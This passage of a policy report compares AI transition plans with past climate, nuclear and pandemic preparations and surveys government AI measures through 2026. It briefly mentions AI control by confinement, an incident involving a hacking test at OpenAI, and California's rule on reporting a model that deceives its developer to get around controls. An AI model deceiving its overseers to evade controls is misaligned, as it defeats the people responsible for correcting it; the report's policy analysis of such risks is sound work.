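MIRI and Alexander disagree about how much other countries matter. MIRI estimates that if America and China paused without enforcing the pause elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years. Alexander says that including other countries in Plan A isn't strictly necessary, because none of them can do much with AI. If MIRI is right, a decade-long deal would need other countries' cooperation or a way to coerce them.

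MIRI's plan would offer other countries security and access to AI infrastructure if they joined, and would sanction some that refused. Under Plan A, other countries would accept the rules in exchange for data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth it produces, but would have almost no vote. The Executive Council in MIRI's plan could admit countries with leverage over AI development. Taiwan, home of the chipmaker TSMC, is an obvious candidate, but China would be very unlikely to accept it as a member.

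Proposals from outside the eight plans would give these countries a larger role. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) suggests that "bridge powers" build advanced AI together, citing the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. These countries could specialise in reliable systems for industries that need to control their tools, and gain more influence over global rules. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI preparedness robust policy options for Europe* recommends a coalition with Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and India. It also proposes a jointly governed "CERN for AI" with enough compute to train leading models.

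These proposals could conflict with a pause. MIRI's cap would prohibit the large training runs that such a project needs, while Plan A could allow them under its shared capability ceiling. Larsen describes another version, in which an international project develops the most advanced AI and regulation keeps every other project well behind. Middle powers might prefer this version, but the United States and China would have to give up their own leading projects.

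A smaller role for middle powers might be easier to combine with the plans. They could supply inspectors or help judge whether a pause should end. They would have less interest than America or China in hiding either side's violations, though many depend on one of the two for trade or defence.

### The interests of AI systems

Some plans address the moral status of AI systems, meaning whether their interests matter for their own sake, so it doesn't count as left out. Plan A includes staff who look after AI welfare and gives AI systems a right to refuse unpleasant tasks. MacAskill and Moorhouse want people to start designing institutions for the rights of digital beings before AI speeds up research.

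AI welfare still has little influence on the shared measures. Control research depends on confining AI systems, and Plan A's pause would, for several years, confine systems as capable as top human experts. The plan's main text covers the economic effects of the pause but not any harm to the systems. Nobody yet knows whether they can suffer, but if they can, the harm could be very large, because the plan might involve billions of them. Storing weights instead of deleting them is a cheap precaution, but it would not address the objection to confinement.

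A halt at today's level would avoid creating those more capable systems, though people would still use the present ones. The possible interests of AI systems are therefore relevant both to the choice between a halt and Plan A and to how either is carried out.

### Consent, seizure and stalled progress

MIRI's treaty cites a 2025 statement, signed by tens of thousands of people, that called for a ban on superintelligence to last until there was "strong public buy-in". But the treaty's suggested conditions for lifting the halt include agreement among experts but not public support. Plan A would help voters make informed decisions, but Alexander's account of handing authority to AI systems does not include a vote on the handover.

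Governments also could not assume that the public would consent to a slowdown. Partnership on AI's *Planning for more than one future* reports that the strongest resistance in the global discussions was to proposals to pause AI agents. Officials who expect that reaction might prefer not to ask the public. The plan would then be more likely to collapse after the next election, as it did in Kokotajlo's exercise.

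A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objects that Plan A omits another politically plausible move, a government takeover of the AI companies. Among the other texts, Aschenbrenner's government project, which Barnett and Scher reject, comes closest to this. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, reports that President Trump was open to a milder step, partial government ownership of AI companies.

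Government ownership would change how the shared measures work. A testing agency would have to judge models that its own government partly or wholly owned, so independent testing would become more important and harder to maintain. A pause would also reduce the value of the government's investment.

The plans also say little about what governments should do if progress stalls after they have acted. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* includes a scenario in which investors stop funding huge training facilities and AI changes the economy only gradually. Narayanan and Kapoor's approach would suit that future. Alexander says that if AI leads to only a few useful inventions in the 2040s, "none of this really matters one way or the other."

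A commenter on Astral Codex Ten disagrees, because an unnecessary slowdown would delay those inventions. A government could limit the delay by setting dates to review the controls and remove any it cannot justify. It would still have to decide whether slow progress meant the danger had passed or the controls were working. To tell which, it would need to keep tracking research and companies' use of compute even after it relaxed the limits on training.

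## Low-regret measures in climate, nuclear and pandemic policy

For decades, governments have made cheap preparations for dangers that might never come. Supporters argued that these measures would cost little and be useful anyway, much as planners now argue for chip registries and testing agencies. Some worked well, but others cost more than expected or had decayed by the time anyone needed them.

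### Climate measures "worth doing anyway"

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Its 1995 *Summary for Policymakers* on the economics of climate change defined "no regrets" measures as those whose benefits besides limiting climate change, such as lower energy bills and cleaner air, at least equal their cost to society. The summary reported agreement that countries could improve energy efficiency by perhaps 10–30% beyond existing trends over two to three decades, at no net cost or at a profit. This estimate assumed that governments could cheaply remove barriers to profitable investments.

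The United States had already built its climate policy on this idea, according to *U.S. Global Climate Change Policy* (Parker and Blodgett 2009). The first Bush administration issued a "No Regrets" plan in 1992, and the Clinton administration expanded it. Both relied mainly on voluntary programmes, such as one that encouraged firms to install efficient lighting. Agreement was easy because the measures demanded little. The 1992 climate convention set rich countries a non-binding aim of returning emissions to their 1990 level by 2000, and neither administration had to ask Congress for new powers.

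| | US emissions in 2000, compared with 1990 |
|---|---|
| Bush forecast without the measures | 13% higher |
| Bush forecast with the measures | 1.4–6% higher |
| Clinton's goal in 1993 | No change |
| Actual result | About 14% higher |

Emissions rose by more than the Bush administration had forecast they would if the country did nothing. About five-sixths of the shortfall came from underestimating what emissions would be without the Clinton administration's programmes. By 1997 the administration had raised its forecast of those emissions in 2000 by 157 million tonnes of carbon, and lowered its estimate of what the programmes would save from 109 to 76 million tonnes. It blamed unexpected economic growth and Congress's failure to fund the programmes fully. Unlike the voluntary programmes, a legal cap would have required deeper cuts as the economy grew.

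### The Michigan insulation trial

Fewer people buy insulation than its predicted savings would seem to justify. Economists have suggested that homeowners lack information or cannot borrow, or that landlords have little reason to pay for work that saves their tenants money. A simpler explanation is that insulation saves less than engineers predict.

In *Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver?*, Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram (2018) tested this on the Weatherization Assistance Program, which pays for insulation, new furnaces and similar work in the homes of poor Americans. The programme has served more than seven million households since 1976. It funds only improvements whose predicted savings, based on an engineering model, at least equal their cost.

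The researchers could not deny people a public benefit at random, so they randomly encouraged people to apply for it. In a sample of about 30,000 Michigan households, they encouraged a quarter with phone calls, home visits and help with the paperwork. This raised the share of homes that had the energy-saving work done from about 1% to 6%. The researchers then compared energy use across all the homes in each group, including those that had no work done. If work on an extra 5% of homes lowers a group's average use by 1%, those homes must have cut their use by about 20% on average, which is roughly what the researchers found.

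The work cost an average of $4,585 per home. These results assume that the improvements last 16 years:

| Per home | Engineering model | Trial |
|---|---|---|
| Energy saved per year (million BTU) | 56 | 17 |
| Money saved per year | $653 | $232 |
| Annual return on the investment | About 12% | −2.3% |
| Cost per ton of carbon dioxide avoided | $38 | $201 |

At $232 a year, the savings over 16 years come to about $3,700, which is less than the cost of the work even without counting interest. Most of the encouraged households never had the work done, although it was free, and the researchers also spent more than $1,000 on recruitment for each home that did.

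Households did not cancel out the savings by turning up the heating. Surveyors measured the temperature in several hundred homes and found no significant difference. Fowlie and colleagues think the engineering model is the most likely cause, since it overestimated the homes' gas use before the work by more than 25%.

At the time, the US government valued the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide at about $38, so the programme looked wasteful as climate policy, at $201 per ton avoided. *Measuring the Welfare Effects of Residential Energy Efficiency Programs* (Allcott and Greenstone 2017) now uses a newer official estimate of $190, which would nearly justify the expense. But that justification depends on insulation's benefit to the climate, so it doesn't make insulation a no-regrets measure.

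### The critics of the trial

ACEEE (2015), an American group that promotes energy efficiency, strongly criticised an early version of the study. It objected that the researchers had generalised from one programme in one state, ignored benefits such as safer and more comfortable homes, and publicised the work before peer review. A leading economics journal published the study in 2018, which settled the complaint about peer review but not the other two.

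The Energy Department, which runs the programme, defended it in more detail in *Getting It Right* (2015). The department argued that about 15% of the trial's costs were for health and safety repairs. Without those repairs, the work would have cost about $3,900 per home, still slightly more than the savings.

Its point about the choice of homes is stronger. The Michigan homes used unusually little energy, and the department calculated that a 20% cut in more typical homes would save about 60% more, or roughly $370 a year, which would just cover the trial's costs at 3% interest. The trial also took place while an economic stimulus was rapidly expanding the programme. The department's researchers found that energy savings were worth 1.4 times their cost before the stimulus and slightly less than their cost during it.

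The department also said that total benefits were about four times the costs once it included health and safety. This figure is much less certain. Fowlie and colleagues point out that nearly $5,000 of the claimed benefit per home came from preventing deaths. The department's researchers estimated that amount from a survey that asked whether anyone had needed medical attention because the home was too hot or too cold.

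Results from other states suggest that Michigan's shortfall in energy savings was unusually large, but that such shortfalls are common. Allcott and Greenstone found that home improvements in Wisconsin delivered 68% of the predicted savings, and they cite seven academic studies with an average of 55%. *Decomposing the Wedge Between Projected and Realized Returns in Energy Efficiency Programs* (Christensen, Francisco and colleagues, 2021) attributes up to 41% of the shortfall in Illinois to errors in engineering models and 43% to differences in workmanship. Better models and workmanship could therefore make more of these projects pay for themselves.

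The software used in Wisconsin had repeatedly passed an official validation process, in which testers compared its results with those of other software. Programs can pass such a test because they share a mistaken assumption, and rival transition plans can agree on a measure for the same reason.

### Cheap steps in place of costly ones

The IPCC's 1995 summary said that the risk of serious damage was a reason to go beyond no-regrets measures. But the US Senate rejected a mandatory limit on emissions by 55 votes to 43 in 2003, and by 60 to 38 in 2005. These votes don't prove that the voluntary programmes had weakened support for a limit, because a senator worried about costs would have preferred voluntary programmes anyway.

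Research on public opinion gives more direct evidence. According to Raimi (2022), many researchers have found that efforts to change people's own behaviour can reduce their support for climate policy. One explanation is that an easy step gives people false hope of avoiding a painful one. Raimi recommends telling people accurately how much each step achieves and presenting it as part of a larger goal.

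If easy steps do replace harder ones, the loss could be large. Allcott and Greenstone calculate that even well-designed subsidies for home improvements would achieve a tiny fraction of the gains from taxing energy according to the damage its pollution causes. One reason is that few households join subsidy programmes, whereas everyone would pay the tax.

### The hotline and weapon locks

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, and the Soviet government announced over the radio that it would withdraw its missiles. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link, which was working by the end of August. The link cost very little, and during the 1967 war between Israel and its neighbours, President Johnson used it to explain that American aircraft were on their way to help a damaged American ship,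 not to join the fighting.

A hotline works only if both sides are willing to talk. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry declined a call from the American defence secretary. The agreement between Presidents Trump and Xi to share information about AI dangers could fail in the same way.

A safeguard that costs little may still meet resistance from the people who have to use it, as locks on nuclear weapons did. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, so that a thief or a rogue officer could not set one off without a code. The locks were cheap compared with the weapons, but some officers feared that a missing code would stop them from firing in a war. American missile submarines had no comparable system until 1997, and Britain's air force protected its nuclear bombs with little more than a bicycle-lock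 key until it retired the last one in 1998.

Each superpower also had an interest in the other's weapons being safe. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI, including one by Ding on American help with nuclear safety in Russia and China. Ding found that sharing the more complex technologies required close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. Companies or countries sharing methods for controlling AI could face the same difficulty.

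### Vela and the test bans

The closest precedent for research on AI verification is Vela, an American programme to detect nuclear tests. It began in 1959, when the nuclear powers were negotiating a test ban and could not agree on how to catch violations. Vela funded seismometers to detect underground explosions and satellites to detect those in the atmosphere and in space.

Vela would have been worth having without any treaty, and in that sense it was a better no-regrets measure than the Michigan insulation. Its seismometers collected data that helped confirm the theory of plate tectonics, and its satellites discovered gamma-ray bursts, which come from violent events in distant galaxies.

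The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the first test ban in August 1963, about ten weeks before the first Vela detection satellites reached orbit. The main obstacle had been the number of inspections to check for underground tests. The Americans wanted seven a year and the Soviets offered two or three. They finally left underground tests out of the treaty and banned all others, which each side expected to be able to detect from outside the other's territory.

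Detection of nuclear tests has since improved much faster than the politics of banning them. The monitoring network for the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty detected all six of North Korea's declared tests, but the treaty is still not in force because the United States, China and several other countries whose ratification it requires have not ratified it. Some detections also remain disputed. In 1979 a Vela satellite recorded a double flash, typical of a nuclear explosion, in the far south of the Atlantic or Indian Ocean, and experts still disagree about its cause.

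Two broader agreements had even less to do with technology. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put all dangerous nuclear work under an international body. Hatz cites work by Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They think the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 became possible only when the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. Like the Soviet Union, China could object that an AI agreement would preserve an American lead, and better chip monitoring would not remove that objection.

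### The country that was best prepared for a pandemic

Few people opposed pandemic preparation in principle. In 2016 an international commission organised by the US National Academy of Medicine proposed spending $4.5 billion a year worldwide on preparation, and estimated the expected losses from pandemics at about $60 billion a year.

In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the first Global Health Security Index with the Economist Intelligence Unit. It scored 195 countries on matters such as laboratories, disease surveillance and emergency plans. The United States came first, with 83.5 points out of 100, but more than a million Americans later died of COVID-19. New Zealand, which ranked 35th, had fewer deaths than normal over 2020 and 2021.

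Researchers have since disagreed about whether the index was misleading in general or just wrong about the United States. In 2020 Haider and colleagues found no correlation between countries' scores and their COVID-19 death rates. But low-scoring countries tend to have younger populations and to leave more deaths unrecorded. Ledesma and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the index, corrected for both in *BMJ Global Health* in 2023. They found that countries with higher scores had fewer excess deaths, although the United States was still an exception.

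A large 2022 study in *The Lancet* also adjusted for age and other factors, and found no clear link between preparedness scores and rates of infection or death. But it found fewer infections in countries where people trusted one another and their government. If trust was the cause, raising people's trust in one another to at least Denmark's level in every country might have reduced infections worldwide by about 40%.

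On this evidence, the index probably measured something useful, but it recorded a country's capacities better than it predicted how well the country would use them. America's excellent laboratories, for example, lost several weeks in February 2020 because the government's test kits were faulty and regulators were slow to let laboratories use their own.

### Stockpiles that nobody refilled

Some pandemic preparations had lapsed by 2020. The US government released about 85 million N95 masks from its emergency stockpile during the 2009 flu pandemic and never replaced most of them. In March 2020 the stockpile held about 12 million, while officials estimated that the country could need 3.5 billion in a year.

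Starting in 2006, California spent more than $200 million on mobile hospitals, ventilators and 50 million masks. In 2011, during a budget crisis, it stopped paying for their upkeep. This saved at most $5.8 million a year, less than 3% of the original cost, but nobody would notice the loss until the next pandemic.

South Korea did better because it had prepared after a frightening outbreak in 2015, when MERS, another coronavirus, killed 38 people there. The government then gave itself the power to approve new tests quickly in an emergency, and in 2020 it approved a COVID-19 test about two weeks after finding its first case.

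### Where AI differs

N95 masks last for years in storage, but a test for AI models can become useless within months, once every new model gets nearly full marks. A testing agency that lost its budget for two years would have to start almost from scratch. The relevant cost of AI testing is therefore its annual budget for as long as the danger lasts.

A checklist of AI preparations could mislead people as the health index did. A country could have a chip registry, a testing agency and an emergency plan, but its officials could still hesitate to act. OpenAI had a working alarm in June 2026, but its staff let the hacking test continue. Realistic trials, such as paying a team to hide chips from the registry, would give better evidence of readiness than a checklist.

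Governments preparing for superintelligence have much less time to find and correct mistakes than these earlier programmes did. The insulation programme had been running for 35 years before researchers began the Michigan trial, and Vela took four years to launch its first satellites. If the AI Futures Project is even roughly right to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, governments will have to test measures while introducing them, and set dates for dropping the ones that fail.

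Nuclear and pandemic planners could also study real disasters. AI has had incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face, but no catastrophe on the scale of Hiroshima or the 1918 flu. AI planners therefore have less evidence about which measures work, and voters have less reason to pay for them.

According to Hatz, critics of the nuclear comparison also point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, that private companies do much of the development, and that software is hard to detect. Seismometers can pick up an underground nuclear test from thousands of kilometres away, whereas a training run may look from outside like any other work in a data centre. Hatz replies that the comparison can still be useful, because it helps to learn that a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

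One nuclear lesson may apply to AI despite these differences. According to research by Zaidi and Dafoe that Hatz reviews, the shock of the atomic bomb led governments between 1944 and 1951 to seriously consider proposals for international control that they would normally have dismissed as naive. An AI disaster that people survived might create a similar opportunity. Governments could make better use of it if they already had a draft treaty and working verification equipment, but AI is advancing so quickly that they might have much less than seven years to act.

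## Which shared measures governments adopted, 2023–2026

By December 2026, at least one major government had adopted some form of each of the six shared measures. Much of what governments adopted was voluntary, and some of the binding rules applied only in one American state or only to exports.

In the table, "binding" means a law or rule in force requires companies or officials to act. "Voluntary" covers guidance, grants and programmes that nobody has to join. "Proposed" covers bills and drafts, and "none" means no known public measure.

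| Measure | United States | European Union | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight security | Binding in California; voluntary elsewhere | Binding | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Chip tracking | Binding customer checks on exports; location checks proposed | None | None | None |
| Government testing | Voluntary | Binding | Voluntary | Binding for content; voluntary for extreme risks |
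| Reporting duties | Binding in California, and in New York from January 2027; proposed federally | Binding | None | Binding for cybersecurity incidents |
| Emergency preparation | Voluntary | Voluntary; DNA screening proposed | Voluntary | Binding on officials |
| Alignment research | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |

The EU has the most extensive binding rules for advanced models, although most transition planners write for readers in Washington. China's binding rules have other aims. Since August 2023, companies there have had to pass a security assessment, mainly of political content, before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. China's general rules on cybersecurity incidents also cover AI companies. Since February 2025, its national emergency plan has listed AI among the dangers officials must prepare for.

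### The order of October 2023

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 touched on at least five of the six measures. Any company training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP had to tell the government about the training, how it protected the weights and the results of its safety tests. The order also started work on guidelines for testing models and on the screening of synthetic DNA purchases.

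Owners of very large computing clusters in the United States had to report the clusters' size and location, the closest the country has come to a domestic chip registry. The threshold was 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, or roughly 50,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, depending on the type of arithmetic. MIRI's draft treaty would set its limit at 16 H100 chips.

The executive order's reporting duties relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilisation. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. An earlier proposal would have required American cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report those who trained large models. The department had finalised neither rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. In its Action Plan, the White House wrote that the order had "foreshadowed an onerous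 regulatory regime".

In its last week in office, the Biden administration issued a binding federal rule on weight security, which required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models to many countries. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before most companies had to comply.

### The testing bodies

Britain and the United States both kept their AI testing bodies but renamed them. Britain gave its AI taskforce £100 million in 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November, the same week that the United States announced its own institute. In February 2025 Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute and said it would not work on bias or free speech. In June the United States renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The American body's budget is still about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British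 institute's.

The American centre's latest name refers to "super intelligence", the term President Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". American officials now use it for AI in general, so it does not necessarily mean AI that far exceeds human ability.

The executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary access to models before release and, according to the commentary republished by GCSP, rejects compulsory licensing. That same month, however, the government restricted access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to American citizens. Congress had passed no law on the release of AI models, so officials must have used existing powers or relied on Anthropic's cooperation. The restriction went much further than any of the six shared measures, and there was no published rule for when other companies would face the same.

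### What became of the Action Plan

The White House published its Action Plan on 23 July 2025. President Trump signed three executive orders on AI the same day, but none was about a shared measure. They covered faster permits for data centres, exports of American AI, and political bias in the models that federal agencies buy.

The plan also directed CAISI to study Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points. CAISI published its first results, on DeepSeek's models, about ten weeks later. The government moved more slowly on securing model weights. NIST has drafted guidelines for AI data centres, but in August 2026 the Institute for Progress was still asking the government for weight-security guidelines. The plan also proposed a research programme on interpretability and control, led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, but set no budget for the programme.

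### Reporting laws in California, New York and Europe

American states have passed many AI laws, but few of them deal with the dangers that the transition plans address. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) counts more than 1,200 state AI bills in 2025, of which almost 150 became law. Their subjects range from deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) to biased hiring software. Two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, apply specifically to developers of the most advanced models.

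| Law | Deadline for reporting an incident | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | About 72 hours | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

SB 53 also requires large developers to publish their safety plans, including how they protect unreleased weights, and it protects employees who report serious dangers. But it lets companies choose their level of protection, so a company that publishes a weak plan and follows it has complied.

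The law's definition of an incident is also narrow. A company must report a theft of weights or a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. It must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly increases the risk of a catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so only the rule on deception could have required OpenAI to report it. The warning signs that OpenAI's staff saw in May and June would have been even less likely to qualify.

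The European rules are stricter. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. It also allows the European Commission to evaluate models itself. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how companies can meet these duties. It gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, such as the theft of its weights, even if nobody is hurt. Signing the Code is optional, and Meta refused to, but it still has to comply with the Act.

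Congress has not created a comparable federal duty. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which would regulate models above a compute threshold. President Trump had ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

### Chip rules and chip bills

The United States tightened its chip controls in November 2026. According to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), a new rule is meant to stop companies from the more than 20 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, from using advanced chips in data centres abroad. Chip exporters and data centres must check who owns or controls their customers. Sales of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, and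 companies with sales already under way have 90 days to get one.

The rule partly closes the gap that rented chips leave in a registry. One of the five countries is Thailand, where Moonshot AI reportedly rented its chips. The Commerce Department issued it as an "interim final rule", which let the department skip the usual public consultation. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

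Congress may add further controls through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill.

| Bill | Main provision | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | No sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months | Cleared in December to join the defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Security checks on exported chips | Passed a House committee in March; under negotiation for the defence bill in November |
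| MATCH Act | Wider controls on chipmaking equipment | Still a bill in August |

Senator Jim Banks got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's version of the defence bill in July (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three export-control bills to the final version and needed only approval from Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee. Scott gave it on 3 December. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than 50 years, so the measures have a good chance of becoming law.

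The Chip Security Act is the bill closest to the chip tracking that the transition plans describe. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March. The bill would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism for chips exported to or moved within foreign countries. The department could choose location signals, periodic inspections or another method.

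Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that owners could move incriminating items off-site before a scheduled inspection, and that a year is too long to wait. Both objections seem reasonable. If the bill became law in December 2026, the requirement might not apply until the end of 2027, the year the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher. The bill also leaves out chips that stay in the United States, so China could not use the resulting records to check US compliance with an agreement.

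In March the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told him that the company could do the tracking (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia never put this in writing and did not respond to requests for confirmation.

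### Talks between America and China

The US and Chinese governments held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, when Xi visited Washington, the two presidents agreed to continue the dialogue and create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes almost identical statements from the two governments, except that the Americans call the subject "super intelligence" and the Chinese call it AI.

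EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that by mid-November the US and Chinese governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report or what should happen after a warning. The article cites Christopher LaRoche, who fears that without shared criteria one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the next talks to cover checks on models before release and human authority over important decisions, but the Chinese summary mentioned neither.

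The next exchange was due in November, but by 17 November neither government had announced a date. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen two days later. Trump said afterwards that both favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He also said that day that he would not allow strong regulation that suppressed the technology. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, expected the two to meet again in Miami in December.

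The talks are still far from the agreements that MIRI and the AI Futures Project want. An incident channel does not limit either country's AI development or require either to let inspectors in. It could help in an emergency, as the nuclear hotline did, if officials agree on when to use it.

On 16 October, China also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would restrict deploying certain models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites or apps, and it exempts technology that is already public. Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The controls would limit what Chinese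 companies send abroad but would not make the companies' servers harder to break into.

### What governments did that few plans asked for

Governments also acted quickly on matters that most of the plans omit. The United States issued its order on data centre permits on the same day as the Action Plan, while federal reporting duties are still in draft more than three years after the Biden order. The Action Plan and the Institute for Progress's list both include faster permits.

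In December 2025 President Trump decided to allow sales of some advanced chips to China in return for a share of the revenue. Hardly any planner had recommended this, since supporters of a race want to keep such chips from China and supporters of a halt want fewer untracked chips anywhere. In practice the policy lasted less than a year. Nvidia stopped selling AI chips to China in November 2026 even though it had permission, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

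Lawmakers passed far more legislation on deepfakes than on superintelligence. Curl and Rozenshtein report that nearly all American states have banned sexual deepfakes made without consent, and more than half regulate deceptive AI-generated material in election campaigns. Congress passed its own law on intimate images in 2025, when it had passed no binding rules for the most powerful models.

### Three explanations

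Governments may have chosen measures that put little burden on industry, responded to highly visible incidents, or adopted measures that served goals they already had. The next table rates how well each explanation fits seven decisions. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Decision | Cheap for industry? | Followed a visible incident? | Served an existing goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing of models | Yes | No | Yes, national security |
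| Revoking the 2023 order | Yes | No | Yes, deregulation |
| Faster data centre permits | Yes | No | Yes, economic growth |
| Approval of chip sales to China | Yes | No | Mixed: revenue, but a smaller lead |
| California's SB 53 | Fairly | No | Partly, consumer protection |
| Laws against deepfakes | Mostly | Yes | Yes, protecting privacy and elections |
| Chip controls of November 2026 | No | Yes | Yes, competition with China |

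Cost explains much of why governments adopted some shared measures and not others. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety obligations and possible liability on developers, and a year later signed SB 53, which mainly requires disclosure. The American testing system is voluntary, and no government requires the expensive higher levels of security for model weights.

But the cost to companies doesn't explain why the US adopted chip controls or why governments spend so little on alignment research. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in early 2025 after the US government stopped its sales of one chip to China, and the government has since imposed wider restrictions. Governments could have funded much more alignment research without burdening industry, since grants cost companies nothing and some companies would welcome them.

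Visible incidents seem to have affected the timing of measures more than their content. The November chip rule came days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, briefly stepped down following reports about his personal conduct, including a relationship with an associate at Megaspeed, a company that bought Nvidia chips. Investigators suspect that some of those chips went to China. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) connects the rule to the scandal. But officials could hardly have written the rule's 132 pages in a few days, and Senator Banks had put the AI OVERWATCH Act into the defence bill four months earlier.

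The Hugging Face attack is a better test because planners had warned about this kind of incident. Two months later, America and China agreed on their incident channel. However, Bessent had already announced a plan in May for the two countries to keep advanced models from terrorists, so some cooperation was under way before the attack. By early December, the US federal government had created no general duty to report such incidents, even though that measure would have applied most directly to the attack.

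The third explanation fits the most decisions. For example, the Biden order required reports on large domestic computing clusters, while the November rule requires checks on customers abroad. Both are forms of chip tracking, but the Trump administration kept only the one that served competition with China. The testing bodies have also focused increasingly on national security.

This explanation is also the easiest to adjust after the fact, because governments have many goals. Someone could cite revenue to explain the chip sales of December 2025 and national security to explain the restrictions of November 2026. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reports divisions within the administration over overseas chip sales, so the policy may depend on which officials prevail. The explanation is useful only if it can be used to predict policy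 in advance, for example that the United States will require location checks on exported chips before it creates a domestic chip registry.

### Did the plans have any influence?

The Biden order came before all eight plans. Buterin's essay, the earliest, appeared four weeks later, and by then Britain and the United States had also announced their testing bodies. These dates rule out the simplest account, in which planners proposed the measures and governments then adopted them. Some planners may have included reporting duties and government testing because governments were already working on them, which would partly explain why the plans and government policy agree.

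People close to the plans did influence policy. Politico reported in December 2023 that researchers at RAND helped shape the Biden order's reporting requirements. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, co-sponsored SB 1047. After the veto, Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, also wrote SB 53. These cases show that specialists with access to lawmakers can affect the text of a law, but not that a published transition plan did so.

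Better evidence that a plan influenced a government would come from details the government was unlikely to choose by itself. A regulation that required protection at RAND's SL4, for example, would almost certainly have drawn on RAND's work. The 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP threshold is weaker evidence, because legislators could have copied it from the Biden order without reading any plan. Drafts, meeting records and officials' testimony could show where a provision came from, but governments often keep these private for years.

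The strongest sign that these plans had influenced a government would be if it adopted a measure that conflicts with its earlier aims. The United States has wanted to track its exported chips since long before most of these plans appeared. If it also registered the chips in American data centres and let Chinese inspectors check the list, competition with China could not explain the decision. An argument like those of MIRI or the AI Futures Project would then be a much more likely cause, especially if officials cited it and no recent disaster had forced them to act.
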